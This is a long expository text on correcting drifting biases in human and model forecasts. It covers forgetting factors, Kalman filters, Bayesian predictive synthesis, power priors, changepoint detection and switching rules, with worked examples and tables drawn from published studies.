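Wang, Goude and Yao (2026) combine both uses of forgetting in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*. They forecast daily electricity demand in France from January 2019 to mid-January 2021, a period of 746 days that includes the first COVID-19 lockdown. They trained seven forecasting models on data from 2012 to 2018 and then left them unchanged.

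Their method has two stages:

1. Sixteen corrections run side by side. Each predicts demand from a weighted sum of the seven forecasts plus a constant, and refits the weights and the constant every day. The constant can absorb an error that all seven forecasts share. The corrections differ only in how fast they forget. Fifteen use factors from 0.950 to 0.9998, and one doesn't forget.
2. A separate rule combines the 16 corrected forecasts with the seven raw ones. A forecast gains weight if it would have pulled earlier combined forecasts toward the actual demand.

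The best rate changed over time. Before the lockdown, the best factor was 0.9990, which gives a total weight of 1,000 days. During the 56-day lockdown, it was 0.9773, which gives 44 days, and afterwards it was 0.9997, which gives about 3,300 days. The next table gives root-mean-square errors in megawatts.

| Method | Before lockdown | Lockdown | After lockdown | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven raw forecasts combined | 690.5 | 2,452.7 | 907.0 | 1,004.0 |
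| Best single rate, chosen afterwards | 657.9 | 1,168.3 | 585.4 | 687.5 |
| Best rate for each period, chosen afterwards | 656.2 | 998.8 | 573.6 | 662.8 |
| Sixteen corrections combined | 653.9 | 1,073.6 | 584.1 | 673.2 |
| Corrections and raw forecasts combined | 623.1 | 1,086.1 | 579.3 | 655.8 |

Most of the improvement came from making a correction at all. One well-chosen rate lowered the overall error by 32%, and combining all 23 forecasts lowered it by a further 5% without needing hindsight to choose a rate. Including the raw forecasts in the combination helped in calm periods and did slight harm during the lockdown. Three methods that estimate their own rate of adaptation, combined with the raw forecasts in the same way, had overall errors between 680.5 and 722.8.

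The paper also proves a bound that explains why the best rate moves. Compared with an ideal correction that changes over time, a correction with total weight h loses at most about

C₁ · dT/h + C₂ · hP

where T is the number of forecasts, d the number of coefficients to estimate, P the total distance that the ideal coefficients travel, and C₁ and C₂ constants. The first term is the cost of noise, which a long memory reduces. The second is the cost of being out of date, which a long memory increases. The sum is smallest when h is proportional to √(dT/P), so four times as much movement calls for half the memory. Nobody knows P in advance, which is the reason for running several rates.

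### Mixing rates with a few dozen errors

Mixing can be illustrated on the invented record with three candidates, λ = 1, 0.8 and 0.6, weighted by how well they corrected past forecasts, using normal distributions with variance 1. If the squared errors matched their expected totals, λ = 0.6 would get about 55% of the weight, λ = 0.8 about 40%, and the plain average (λ = 1) the small remainder. The mixed estimate of the bias would be −0.44, which has the right sign and is closer to −1 than the −0.19 from λ = 0.8 alone.

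These weights depend on the same three errors that determined the choice of a single rate. The French system had 56 errors from the lockdown alone, more than twice as many as the expert's entire record. Its guarantee includes a term for the extra error made while learning which candidate to trust. Per forecast, this term grows with √(N/T), where N is the number of candidates and T is the number of errors. With 24 errors, it would be 5.6 times as large as in the French test for 23 candidates, and still 2.3 times as large for four. An analyst with a few dozen errors should therefore mix at most three or four widely spaced rates.

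Pooling 40 experts with 24 errors each gives the analyst 960 errors, which could be used to choose one rate for all the experts while still estimating each expert's bias separately. This works well if the experts' biases change at different times, because the record then contains many changes to learn from. If one event shifted everyone's bias at once, the record contains only one such change. The French test has the same limitation. It covers 746 days but only one lockdown, so it is better evidence that the best rate can change than of how quickly to discount old errors next time.

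## Modelling bias as a quantity that drifts

The third approach assumes that an expert's bias changes a little from one forecast to the next, and derives from this how much evidence an old error still provides about the current bias. With a forgetting factor, the analyst chooses how fast old errors lose weight without having to explain why they do.

The simplest version has two equations:

eₜ = bₜ + noise, where the noise has variance V

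bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + change, where the change has variance W

Here eₜ is the forecast error at step t and bₜ is the bias at that step. The noise and the changes in bias are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, so the bias follows a random walk and is as likely to rise as to fall at each step. The two equations form a state-space model, in which noisy observations give evidence about an unseen quantity that changes over time. Setting W = 0 makes the bias constant, as in the first approach.

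This state-space model lets the bias change over time. Satopää and colleagues also used a state-space model for a geopolitical forecasting tournament, but theirs kept the biases fixed and let the crowd's belief about each event change.

### One update by hand

The Kalman filter keeps track of two numbers: an estimate m of the bias, and a variance C that measures how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose V = 1, W = 0.05, m = +0.5 and C = 0.45, and the next error turns out to be −1. The update has four steps:

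1. Widen the uncertainty. The bias may have moved since the last error, so the variance rises to R = C + W = 0.50. The estimate stays at +0.5.
2. Compute the gain, K = R/(R + V) = 0.50/1.50 = 0.33. The gain is the share of the latest surprise that goes into the estimate.
3. Move the estimate. The surprise is −1 − 0.5 = −1.5, so the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.33 × (−1.5) = 0.
4. Shrink the uncertainty. The new error is evidence about the bias, so the variance falls to C = (1 − K) × R = 0.33.

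The gain increases with the analyst's uncertainty about the bias relative to the noise in a single error. If one more error arrives at each later step, the gain falls to 0.28, then 0.25, then 0.23, and eventually settles at 0.20.

In a period with no resolved question, the analyst carries out only the first step, so the estimate stays the same and the variance grows by W. Six such periods raise the variance from its settled value of 0.20 to 0.50. It grows by W once more before the next error, reaching 0.55, which gives a gain of 0.35. The first error after the gap therefore moves the estimate almost twice as far as usual.

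If several questions resolve in the same period, the analyst widens the uncertainty once and then applies the other steps to each error in turn. The order of the errors does not affect the result, so the analyst does not have to rank questions from the same week arbitrarily, as fading by question requires.

### How drift leads to forgetting

The gain settles when the widening at each step exactly offsets the shrinking. The shrunken variance C always equals K × V, so at that point R = KV + W. Writing q for the ratio W/V and putting this into the formula for the gain gives

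K = (K + q)/(K + q + 1)

Multiplying out leaves K² + qK − q = 0, whose positive solution is

K = (−q + √(q² + 4q))/2

With q = 0.05, the square root is 0.45 and K = (0.45 − 0.05)/2 = 0.2. The update rule, m + K × (eₜ − m), can be rewritten as (1 − K) × m + K × eₜ, which is the exponential forgetting formula with λ = 1 − K, or 0.8 here. Exponential forgetting is therefore the best way to estimate a bias that follows a random walk, once the record is long enough for the gain to settle.

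The relation can be inverted to give q = (1 − λ)²/λ, so anyone who uses a forgetting factor can work out how much drift it would suit. The table gives the typical size of that drift in standard deviations of the noise.

| λ | q = W/V | Typical move per error | Typical move over 20 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.0004 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.011 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 2.3 |

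An analyst may find the last column easier to judge than λ itself. If they think an expert's bias typically moves by about half a noise standard deviation while 20 questions resolve, a forgetting factor near 0.9 is appropriate.

The model also gives the uncertainty in the bias estimate. At λ = 0.8 the settled variance is 0.2, so the 95% range is the estimate plus or minus 0.88. The effective sample size of 9 at this λ would imply a variance of only 0.11, because that calculation leaves out the drift. The next corrected forecast has an expected squared error of R + V = 1.25, and the analyst can widen the forecast's stated range to match.

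To start the filter, the analyst needs an initial estimate of the bias and a variance for it. The mean bias of similar forecasters and the variance between them are natural choices. With W = 0, these choices reproduce the earlier pooling formula exactly. With W above zero, the group's mean still affects the estimate for a newcomer, but its influence fades as the newcomer's own errors accumulate.

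### Discount factors

West and Harrison's textbook *Bayesian Forecasting and Dynamic Models* (second edition, 1997) sets the drift in a different way. In the widening step, the analyst divides the variance by a discount factor δ below 1 instead of adding W:

R = C/δ

Dividing C = 0.2 by δ = 0.8 gives 0.25, which is equivalent to adding 0.05 to C. The gain settles at 1 − δ, so the discount factor is the same as the forgetting factor.

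The method is most useful when several coefficients drift at once. A model with five coefficients needs five drift variances and ten covariances, and a single discount factor can replace all 15. *Dynamic Model Averaging for Practitioners in Economics and Finance* (2016), which describes a software package for such models, justifies using a discount factor on the grounds that specifying W for each model is difficult. *Adaptive Dynamic Model Averaging with an Application to House Price Forecasting* (2019) adjusts the discount factor as new data arrive, rather than keeping it fixed.

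Discounting can inflate the variance too much when a record has long gaps, because repeated division compounds. Over 20 empty periods, adding W = 0.05 each time raises the variance from 0.2 to 1.2, while dividing by 0.8 raises it to about 17. The next error would then replace almost everything the analyst had learned about the expert. The analyst can avoid this by calculating W once, before the gap, and adding it in every empty period.

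### Probability forecasts

For yes-or-no questions, the analyst can let the shift in the earlier recalibration line drift:

logit(corrected p) = aₜ + c · logit(stated p)

aₜ = aₜ₋₁ + change

The sign of a is opposite to that of the bias, as before. The Kalman steps no longer hold exactly, because a yes or a no isn't a normally distributed measurement, but a close approximation is easy to compute. After widening the variance to R, the analyst takes the corrected probability p and updates

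C = 1/(1/R + p(1 − p))

new a = old a + C × (outcome − p)

where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose that a = 0, c = 1 and R = 0.2, and the expert gives an event a 70% chance. If it happens, a rises to 0.06, and the analyst would correct the next 70% forecast to 71%. If it doesn't happen, a falls to −0.13 and the next 70% becomes 67%.

These steps are small because one yes-or-no outcome contains little information. The term p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, so each question gives no more information than a numerical error with a noise variance of 4. At p = 0.7, the equivalent noise variance is 4.8. If W is 0.05, the settled gain is about 0.10, compared with 0.20 for numerical errors with V = 1. For the same speed of drift, an analyst should therefore discount old probability forecasts more slowly than old numerical forecasts.

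Doctors face a similar problem when a model for predicting patients' outcomes goes out of date. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* adapts McCormick and colleagues' logistic method to survival times. The method uses a discount to widen the uncertainty about old coefficients. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* used a logistic regression with smoothly drifting coefficients for hospitalised COVID-19 patients. Its 28-day model had coefficients reasonably similar to those of an ordinary logistic regression that the researchers recalibrated along the way, so occasional recalibration can be a fair substitute for a full drift model.

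Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% need special treatment, because their log-odds are infinite. In the tournament data of Satopää and colleagues, every one of the 166 questions had at least one forecast of each kind. They changed these to 1% and 99%, and found that the choice of replacement values, within reason, made little difference.

### A drift that a whole group shares

Experts in one field often misjudge the same developments, so their biases may move together. The analyst can split each person's bias into a group part and a personal part:

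eᵢₜ = gₜ + dᵢₜ + noise

The group bias gₜ follows a random walk. Person i's departure from it, dᵢₜ, also drifts, but it is better to shrink this departure toward zero by multiplying it at each step by a number just below 1. With a multiplier of 0.95, about 36% of a departure remains after 20 periods. Without this shrinkage, an expert who stopped forecasting for years would keep the same estimated departure from the group.

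In this model, colleagues' errors update the bias estimate for an expert who has no new errors. Suppose that, after widening, the group bias and each expert's departure from it have a variance of 0.2, and the noise variance V is 1. Ten colleagues then make errors that average 1.5 below what the analyst expected. The departures and noise contribute a variance of (0.2 + 1)/10 = 0.12 to that average, so the gain for the group bias is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.12) = 0.63. The estimated group bias falls by 0.94, and so does the bias estimate for the expert with no new errors.

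The gain is much smaller if the ten colleagues all forecast the same question. In the worst case, their errors all contain the same noise, so averaging doesn't reduce it. The gain is then 0.2/1.22 = 0.16, and the estimate falls by only 0.25. An analyst who treated the ten errors as independent would adjust the estimate by almost four times the right amount.

### Bayesian predictive synthesis

McAlinn and West (2017), in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting*, extend the drift model to several forecasters who each give a full probability distribution. They begin with a hypothetical question: what would the analyst believe about the outcome if each forecaster had named one exact value? Their answer is a regression with drifting coefficients:

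yₜ = θ₀ₜ + θ₁ₜx₁ₜ + … + θ_Jₜx_Jₜ + noise

Here yₜ is the outcome and xⱼₜ is the value from forecaster j. Each forecaster gives a distribution, so xⱼₜ is unobserved and the distribution describes what it might be. The intercept θ₀ₜ absorbs errors that all the forecasters share, and the other coefficients determine how strongly the combined forecast responds to each forecaster. If there is only one forecaster, who gives exact values and whose coefficient is fixed at 1, the intercept is minus the bias and the model reduces to the two equations at the start of this section.

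The computer fits the model by alternating between two steps thousands of times. It first draws a value for every xⱼₜ, using the forecaster's distribution and the known outcome. It then treats those values as data and uses a Kalman filter to draw a path for the coefficients. The spread of the draws measures the uncertainty in the estimates.

McAlinn and West don't require the coefficients to be positive or to add up to 1, and a negative intercept can lower the combined forecast when every forecaster is too high. *Bayesian Predictive Synthesis* (Johnson and West, 2018) describes a more direct correction for an analyst who already has an estimate β of one forecaster's bias. The analyst replaces x with x − β, either before combining the forecasts or inside the combination rule.

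McAlinn and West tested their method on quarterly US inflation. The four forecasters were statistical models that predicted inflation from its own past and, in two cases, also from past interest rates and unemployment. They started the models on data from 1961 to early 1977, learned how to combine them from the quarters up to the end of 1989, and then tested the combination on the 100 quarters from 1990 to 2014. For each quarter, they used only data from before the outcome. The table gives mean squared errors.

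| Method | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.0598 | 0.4156 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.0575 | 0.4275 |
| Weights from model probabilities, no forgetting | 0.0617 | 0.4882 |
| Synthesis fitted to one-quarter forecasts | 0.0512 | 0.4001 |
| Synthesis fitted to four-quarter forecasts | – | 0.3686 |

The synthesis had 11% lower error than the equal-weight average one quarter ahead and, when fitted to the four-quarter horizon, 14% lower error four quarters ahead. By 1990, weighting by model probability had put almost all the weight on one model. The synthesis sharply reduced that model's coefficient during the subprime mortgage crisis. The intercept in the four-quarter version rose before and during the crisis, as all four models became less reliable.

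The horizon used for fitting mattered even more for the stated uncertainty. In forecasts four quarters ahead, the synthesis fitted to one-quarter forecasts lost to the equal-weight average by 85.5 points on a logarithmic score summed over the 100 quarters, while the version fitted to four-quarter forecasts beat the average by 80.5. A record of short-range forecasts may therefore be a poor basis for correcting long-range ones.

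The best memory also depended on the horizon. For the coefficients, McAlinn and West used a discount factor of 0.95 when forecasting one quarter ahead, which corresponds to a total weight of 20 quarters, and 0.99 when forecasting four quarters ahead, which corresponds to 100. They chose these values partly for their forecasting performance, but report that similar values led to the same main conclusions. They didn't separate the intercept's contribution to the improvement from that of the changing coefficients, so the study doesn't measure the value of tracking bias on its own. They also had 51 quarters to learn five coefficients before the test began, more than twice the length of the invented expert's record.

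### Forecasters who come and go

In real surveys, people miss rounds, leave and return. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (Johnson, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters. More than 130 forecasters have taken part since the survey began, and many were absent for long stretches. The average forecast can therefore shift merely because different people answered, as in other survey panels.

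Suppose a combined forecast gives Ana and Ben equal weight. Ana's inflation forecasts average 2% and Ben's average 3%. Their forecasts vary by the same amount and have a correlation of 0.9. This quarter Ana says 3% and Ben doesn't answer. Ana is a point above her usual level, so Ben would probably have been about 0.9 points above his, at 3.9%. The combined forecast should therefore be 3.45%, not the 3% we would get by using Ana's answer alone.

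Johnson and colleagues make this inference for every absent forecaster. Their model treats the missing forecast as an unobserved quantity and estimates it from the forecasts of the people who answered. In the example, Ana's coefficient rises from 0.5 to 0.95, and the rest of Ben's influence moves to the intercept. If Ben's forecasts were unrelated to Ana's, all of his influence would move there. The combined forecast also becomes more uncertain, because Ben's forecast is now an estimate.

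When someone joins, the method reverses the procedure. It gives the newcomer a starting coefficient and adjusts everyone else's so that the combined forecast stays the same when averaged over what the newcomer might forecast. The combined forecast therefore moves on the newcomer's arrival only if their forecast is unexpected. The method can separate changes in membership from changes in skill because the adjustments for entries and exits can be calculated in advance, and any other change in a forecaster's coefficient comes from comparing forecasts with outcomes.

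The separation isn't complete, because the method doesn't model why people miss rounds. In the survey data, forecasters who take part more often tend to make smaller errors. If people also skip rounds when they are least sure of their forecasts, those who answer are a poor guide to what the absentees would have said.

The main test used 99 quarters of one-year-ahead inflation forecasts from 16 forecasters with relatively long records. The first 42 quarters were used to start the model and the remaining 57 to test it. The synthesis had a root-mean-square error 7 to 8% lower than that of an equal-weight average of the available forecasts. Filling each gap with the person's last forecast made that average 3% worse. The improvement in stated uncertainty was larger. The synthesis gave the actual outcomes a probability density about 1.8 times that of the equal-weight average, measured by geometric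 mean.

Most of these gains came during the COVID-19 pandemic and the inflation surge that followed. In the middle of the test period, the synthesis temporarily lost ground to the equal-weight average. During the surge it relied much more on the intercept, as one would expect if most forecasters made the same mistake. But this was one episode, and the authors attribute the better uncertainty estimates mainly to how the method handles missing forecasts.

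The results also depended on the assumed correlation between forecasters. For inflation, the root-mean-square error was between 1.90 and 1.93 with a correlation of 0.5 or more, and between 2.34 and 2.40 with a correlation of zero, compared with 2.07 for equal weights. For unemployment, a correlation of zero worked better, with errors as low as 1.10, compared with 1.70 at best for a correlation of 0.99 and 1.79 for equal weights. A correlation chosen from the results for one variable would therefore have been a poor choice for the other.

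Clark, Ganics and Mertens (2024), in *Constructing Fan Charts from the Ragged Edge of SPF Forecasts*, test more directly whether modelling changing bias in people's forecasts helps. They built two models around the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, one assuming that the forecasts have no predictable errors and the other allowing for biases that vary over time. The second model captured fairly well the departures from rationality that earlier studies had found, but the two models' central forecasts and stated uncertainty were about equally accurate at horizons of up to 16 quarters. A changing bias can exist but be too small or too hard to track for a correction to help.

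### Learning the speed of drift from a short record

All of these methods need a value for W or for the discount factor, and a short record provides little evidence about either. A simple check is to compare the average of the first 12 errors with that of the last 12. With V = 1, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.41 if there is no drift and 0.75 if W = 0.05. A test at the 5% level, with the noise variance known, would detect this drift only about 29% of the time.

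Maximum likelihood, the usual method for estimating W, often gives exactly zero when the true value is small but positive, which *An Alternative Estimation Method of a Time-Varying Parameter Model* (2017) calls the pile-up problem. The filter then becomes the plain average of the whole record, and an analyst could mistake a failure to detect drift for evidence that there is none. Stock and Watson, in *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model*, developed an estimator that is as likely to be too high as too low. In their application to postwar growth in US output per person, maximum likelihood implied that the trend had never changed.

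Their method also needs to be used carefully. *Econometric issues with Laubach and Williams estimates of the natural rate* examined a well-known model of interest rates that uses the method. A mistake in an earlier stage of that model caused the method to find a lot of drift in simulated data that contained none.

Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2015), in *State-space models' dirty little secrets*, found that errors in these variances also make estimates of the unseen quantity less accurate. They noticed the problem when separating polar bears' own movements from the drift of the sea ice. For three of 15 bears, the estimated noise in the ice data was close to zero, although nothing suggested that these bears were on different ice, and the estimated energy use of these three was at the high end of the range.

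The authors then simulated 1,400 series of 100 observations from a model whose unseen quantity tends to return to its average. In 29.6% of them, estimating the variances made the error in the unseen quantity at least 50% larger than with the true values. When they supplied the true noise variance, this happened in only 5.0%. The random walk model did better than the main one, but problems remained when the noise had ten times the standard deviation of the changes. That ratio corresponds to a forgetting factor of about 0.9, well within the range an analyst might choose for an expert's record. Bayesian estimates with vague starting assumptions were never zero, but they were still often wrong, and the problem was harder to notice.

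W only needs to be roughly right. If the true q is 0.05, the best settled gain is 0.2, and the expected squared error of the next corrected forecast is 1.25. A gain of 0.1, which would suit a W between four and five times smaller, raises that error to 1.32, and a gain of 0.4, which would suit a W about five times larger, raises it to 1.33. Setting W to zero gives the plain average, which has an expected squared error of 1.47 with 24 errors. An analyst with a short record is therefore better off choosing a plausible positive W by judgement than accepting an estimate of zero.

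More errors per period also help, because errors from the same period share a bias and differ only by noise. Auger-Méthé and colleagues cite work on animal populations which found that repeated counts in each survey can be more useful than a longer series. The forecasting equivalent is a panel of experts whose biases move together. If ten such experts each contribute one error per period, with independent noise, the chance that the simple check on 24 periods detects the drift rises from 29% to about 70%.

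### What happens after a jump

In the invented record, the bias appears to drop from +1 to −1 in a single step. With W = 0.05, steps have a standard deviation of 0.22, so a move of 2 is about nine standard deviations and practically impossible under the model. The four recent errors move the estimate from +1 to +0.60, +0.28, +0.02 and −0.18. Bringing it within 0.1 of −1 would take 14 errors at the new level.

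The stated uncertainty does not reflect this, because the variance in a Kalman filter with fixed V and W depends on how many errors arrive and when, but not on their size. After the four surprises, the 95% range is still the estimate plus or minus 0.88, or −1.06 to +0.70, which only just includes −1. The model's expected squared error for the next forecast is still 1.25, but the true figure is about 1.8.

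An analyst can detect the problem by looking at the surprises together. None stands out on its own, since the largest, the first, is 1.8 standard deviations from zero. But if the model were right, positive and negative surprises would tend to cancel. The sum of these four is 2.6 standard deviations below zero, and a correct model would produce a sum at least that far from zero, in either direction, less than 1% of the time.

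One response is to increase W, but this amounts to faster forgetting and has the same drawback in calm periods. *Bayesian Ensembling* (2025) found a similar pattern when combining models. Very low forgetting factors did well on data whose behaviour changed greatly, while other methods did better on the rest.

Pooling speeds up the response without requiring a larger W. Suppose the same jump affects ten experts who each make one independent error per period. Averaging their errors reduces the noise variance to 0.1, so q rises from 0.05 to 0.5 and the settled gain from 0.2 to 0.5. Over four periods, the estimate of the shared bias then goes from +1 to 0, −0.5, −0.75 and −0.88, which is close to the new level.

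An analyst with only one expert's record has no such help. A large surprise may be a freak result, which should hardly move the estimate, or the first sign of a lasting change, which should move it a lot. A random walk with a fixed W applies the same gain in both cases, so it reacts too strongly to the freak result and too weakly to the lasting change. *Learning and forgetting using reinforced Bayesian change detection* notes that Kalman filters often lack the flexibility to follow real signals that change, and proposes a model that forgets more when a new observation is unlikely given earlier ones. Models that allow occasional jumps in the bias can also treat the two cases differently, but they need several errors after the surprise to distinguish them.

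## Discounting the record at a sudden break

A drifting-bias model suits an expert whose errors change gradually. But some events, such as a change in government policy or a new technology, alter the conditions of a forecast suddenly. An analyst who can identify such an event may do better to treat the errors before and after it as separate records and give the older one little weight.

After a break, correcting a forecast with the old average error can be worse than leaving it uncorrected. If the bias was b₁ before the break and is b₂ now, the correction leaves a typical miss of b₁ − b₂, compared with b₂ without it. With a long old record and a positive b₁, the correction does harm whenever b₂ is less than half of b₁. This can happen even if the bias keeps its sign. For example, if an expert's bias falls from +1 to +0.4, correcting by the old average leaves a typical miss of 0.6 instead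 of 0.4. In the invented record, where the bias moved from +1 to −1, correcting with the 20 early errors alone gives the next forecast an expected squared error of 5.05, compared with 2 if it is left uncorrected.

### How much of the old record to keep

Even so, the best weight on the old record is not quite zero. Take n₀ old errors and n₁ new ones, with noise variance σ² throughout and a shift of Δ between them. The analyst estimates the current bias as

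w × (old average) + (1 − w) × (new average)

The old average is off by Δ, so the estimate is off by wΔ. Adding the noise in the two averages gives an expected squared miss of

w² × (Δ² + σ²/n₀) + (1 − w)² × σ²/n₁

The first term grows with w and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

w = (σ²/n₁) / (Δ² + σ²/n₀ + σ²/n₁)

With 20 old errors, four new ones and σ = 1, w is 0.83 when nothing has changed, 0.19 when Δ = 1 and 0.06 when Δ = 2. On the invented record, a full reset uses only the last four errors and gives an estimate of −1 with a standard error of 0.5. The best weighting gives about −0.88.

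The formula also limits how much a long history can help. At the best weight, all the old errors together count as much as σ²/(Δ² + σ²/n₀) new ones. However large n₀ is, this can't exceed σ²/Δ², which is one new error for a shift of one noise standard deviation and a quarter of an error for a shift of two. With shifts of this size, 200 old errors would be hardly more useful than 20.

In practice, the analyst has to estimate Δ, usually from the difference between the two averages. In this example, that difference has a standard error of 0.55. The table compares the expected squared miss of four estimates of the current bias.

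| True shift | New errors only | Best weight, shift known | Weight from estimated shift | Weight fixed at 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Once a real shift reaches this size, putting the estimated shift into the formula is worse than ignoring the old errors altogether. When chance pulls the new average toward the old one, the shift looks smaller than it is. The formula then gives more weight to the old average, which pulls the bias estimate further in the same wrong direction.

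Pesaran and Timmermann found the same weakness in simulated economic series. Their "trade-off" method estimates the break's date and size, then calculates how many earlier observations to include. Its forecasts were generally slightly less accurate than forecasts using only the data after the estimated break, although Pesaran and Timmermann also showed theoretically that some older data can help.

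### Choosing the fraction in advance

The last column of the table avoids this problem because the analyst fixes the weight before looking at the new errors. A weight of 0.19 is best for a shift of 1. Since the expected miss depends only on the square of the shift, the same weight is also best on average for shifts of varying size whose mean square is 1. An analyst can choose this mean square by judgement or from breaks in other experts' records.

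Statisticians use a closely related method to combine clinical trials. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, start with the likelihood of the old data, meaning how probable those data would be under each possible value of the unknown quantity. They raise it to a power a₀ between 0 and 1 and use the result as the starting point for analysing the new data. For normally distributed errors, each old error then gets a₀ times the weight of a new one. Setting a₀ = 0 discards the old record, and a₀ = 1 keeps all of it.

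Exponential forgetting gives less weight to each older error, but a power prior gives all errors before the break the same reduced weight. In these terms, the best weight derived above is

a₀ = 1/(1 + n₀Δ²/σ²)

*The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models* (Chen and Ibrahim, 2006) derives the same expression with 2τ² in place of Δ². It assumes that the old and new values are separate draws from one distribution with variance τ², so their squared difference averages 2τ². The formula gives each old error less weight as the old record grows, so a long history can't overwhelm a few new results. With 20 old errors and a typical shift of 1, each old error counts as 1/21 of a new one.

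The choice of a₀ can determine the conclusion. Ibrahim and Chen used an AIDS drug trial with 823 participants as the old data for a similar trial with 183. When the average weight on the old data was 0.02, the 95% interval for the treatment's effect ran from −0.82 to +0.57. At 0.53, it ran from −0.72 to −0.01, just excluding zero. They advise against relying on a single choice of a₀. If the correction is positive at one plausible weight and negative at another, the record doesn't determine its sign.

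### Correcting with the latest errors

Economists who run forecasting models often make a simpler adjustment, called an intercept correction. They assume that the latest error reflects a lasting shift, and adjust the next forecasts by the same amount. In *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, Clements and Hendry (1996) showed that if a model's constant term has shifted once, before the forecast is made, the correction completely removes the resulting bias. They also showed that it carries the noise in the latest error into the new forecast.

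The error variance of a one-step-ahead forecast doubles, which exactly cancels the benefit on the invented record. Averaging the last four errors adds less noise, as long as all four come from after the break.

Clements and Hendry tested both versions on a model of British wages, prices and unemployment. They estimated it on data through 1979, then forecast 1980 to early 1993, when the long-run relationship in the model no longer held. The table gives errors in wage forecasts, in approximate percentages. A positive average means the forecasts were too high on average. The root-mean-square errors combine the published averages and standard deviations.

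| Correction | Root-mean-square error, 1 quarter ahead | Average error, 12 quarters ahead | Standard deviation, 12 quarters ahead | Root-mean-square error, 12 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | +8.9 | 3.7 | 9.6 |
| Latest error | 1.2 | +3.2 | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| Average of latest four errors | 1.1 | +4.1 | 8.0 | 9.0 |

Both corrections improved the forecasts one quarter ahead. At 12 quarters, the single-error correction removed most of the bias but made the forecasts less accurate. The method added the same correction again at each quarter, so the noise in one error accumulated over three years. An analyst would run the same risk by turning an expert's last error on a one-year question into a yearly adjustment for a ten-year forecast.

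### Windows for a break of unknown date

Pesaran and Timmermann also tested methods that, unlike those described so far, don't need a date for the break. One, cross-validation, sets aside the last part of the record (a quarter of it in their simulations), forecasts each of those observations from windows with different starting dates, and keeps the starting date that gave the smallest squared errors. Another, which they call pooling, makes a forecast from every window above a minimum length and averages the forecasts.

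They compared these methods with ones that first estimate the date of the break, using 5,000 simulated series for each kind of break. Large breaks were easier to date, so estimating the date and using only later data generally worked well for them. For one of the small breaks, pooling without a date did particularly well. Date estimates were poor when the break came late. When it came after 75 of 100 observations, the estimated date averaged 62 even for large breaks, so the "new" data often included many observations from before the break.

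Pooling protects only partially on a short record. On the invented record, averaging the estimates from the last three errors, the last four, and so on up to all 24 gives +0.20. This is much less harmful than the full average of +0.67, but it still has the wrong sign because 20 of the 22 windows include errors from before the break.

*Model Instability and Choice of Observation Window* proposes a different search, based on "reversed Cusum" tests. A Cusum test adds up errors in time order and checks whether the total becomes too large to be due to chance. The reversed version starts from the newest observation and works back, which suits a forecaster who mainly wants to know how far back present conditions extend.

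### Keeping track of the probability of a break

A search for one best date hides how uncertain the date is. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, keep every possible date and give each a probability. Their method tracks the run length, the number of observations since the last break. The analyst must supply a hazard rate, which is the probability of a break at each step, and a distribution for the bias after a break. Each new error then leads to these steps:

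1. For every possible run length, calculate how probable the new error was, given only the earlier errors in that run.
2. Multiply each run length's probability by the result, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.
3. Move most of each probability to a run that is one error longer. Move the rest, equal to the hazard rate, to a run length of zero, in case the next error starts a new run.
4. Estimate the current bias under each run length and average the estimates, using the probabilities as weights.

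Suppose the hazard rate is 5% and a new bias is equally likely to be positive or negative, with a standard deviation of 1. To simplify the arithmetic, also suppose the analyst is sure that the first 20 errors in the invented record form one run, and that each of the next four errors is −1. The last column repeats the estimates from the random-walk model with W = 0.05.

| Errors since the jump | Probability of a break | Estimated bias | Random-walk estimate |
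|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | +0.65 | +0.60 |
| 2 | 48% | +0.10 | +0.28 |
| 3 | 79% | −0.42 | +0.02 |
| 4 | 93% | −0.68 | −0.18 |

The two models adjust about equally after the first surprise. After that, the changepoint model adjusts faster, because the second and third errors raise the probability of a break and add evidence about the new level. Later errors also help distinguish a freak result from a lasting change. If the second error had been +1 instead, the probability that a break came with the first would have dropped from 15% to 7%.

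This method also requires choosing a hazard rate, the probability of a break at each observation. With a hazard rate of 1%, the probability of a break after four errors is 71%, and the estimated bias is −0.38. A record with one apparent break provides almost no evidence of how often breaks happen. Adams and MacKay set the rate by hand in all three examples, at one break per 250 observations for rock measurements from a well and for daily share returns, and one per 1,000 weeks for coal-mining disasters. The smallest of these series has about 750 observations.

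Their model also assumes that values before and after a break are independent. The estimate for each run length therefore ignores all errors from before the break, and old errors affect the overall estimate only to the extent that the break remains in doubt. If a break changes the bias only slightly, the independence assumption fails, and the analyst would lose evidence that a power prior would keep.

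### Switching between corrections

Another approach needs no model of breaks. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, consider a forecaster who combines n sources, of which different ones are best at different times. For a bias problem, the sources could be three versions of one expert's forecast: corrected with the full record, corrected with the last four errors, and uncorrected. Their fixed-share rule has two steps after each outcome:

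1. Multiply each source's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η sets the speed of learning, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
2. Take a fixed share α of every weight and divide the total equally among all the sources.

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, write the second step in one line:

new weight = (1 − α) × (weight after step 1) + α/n

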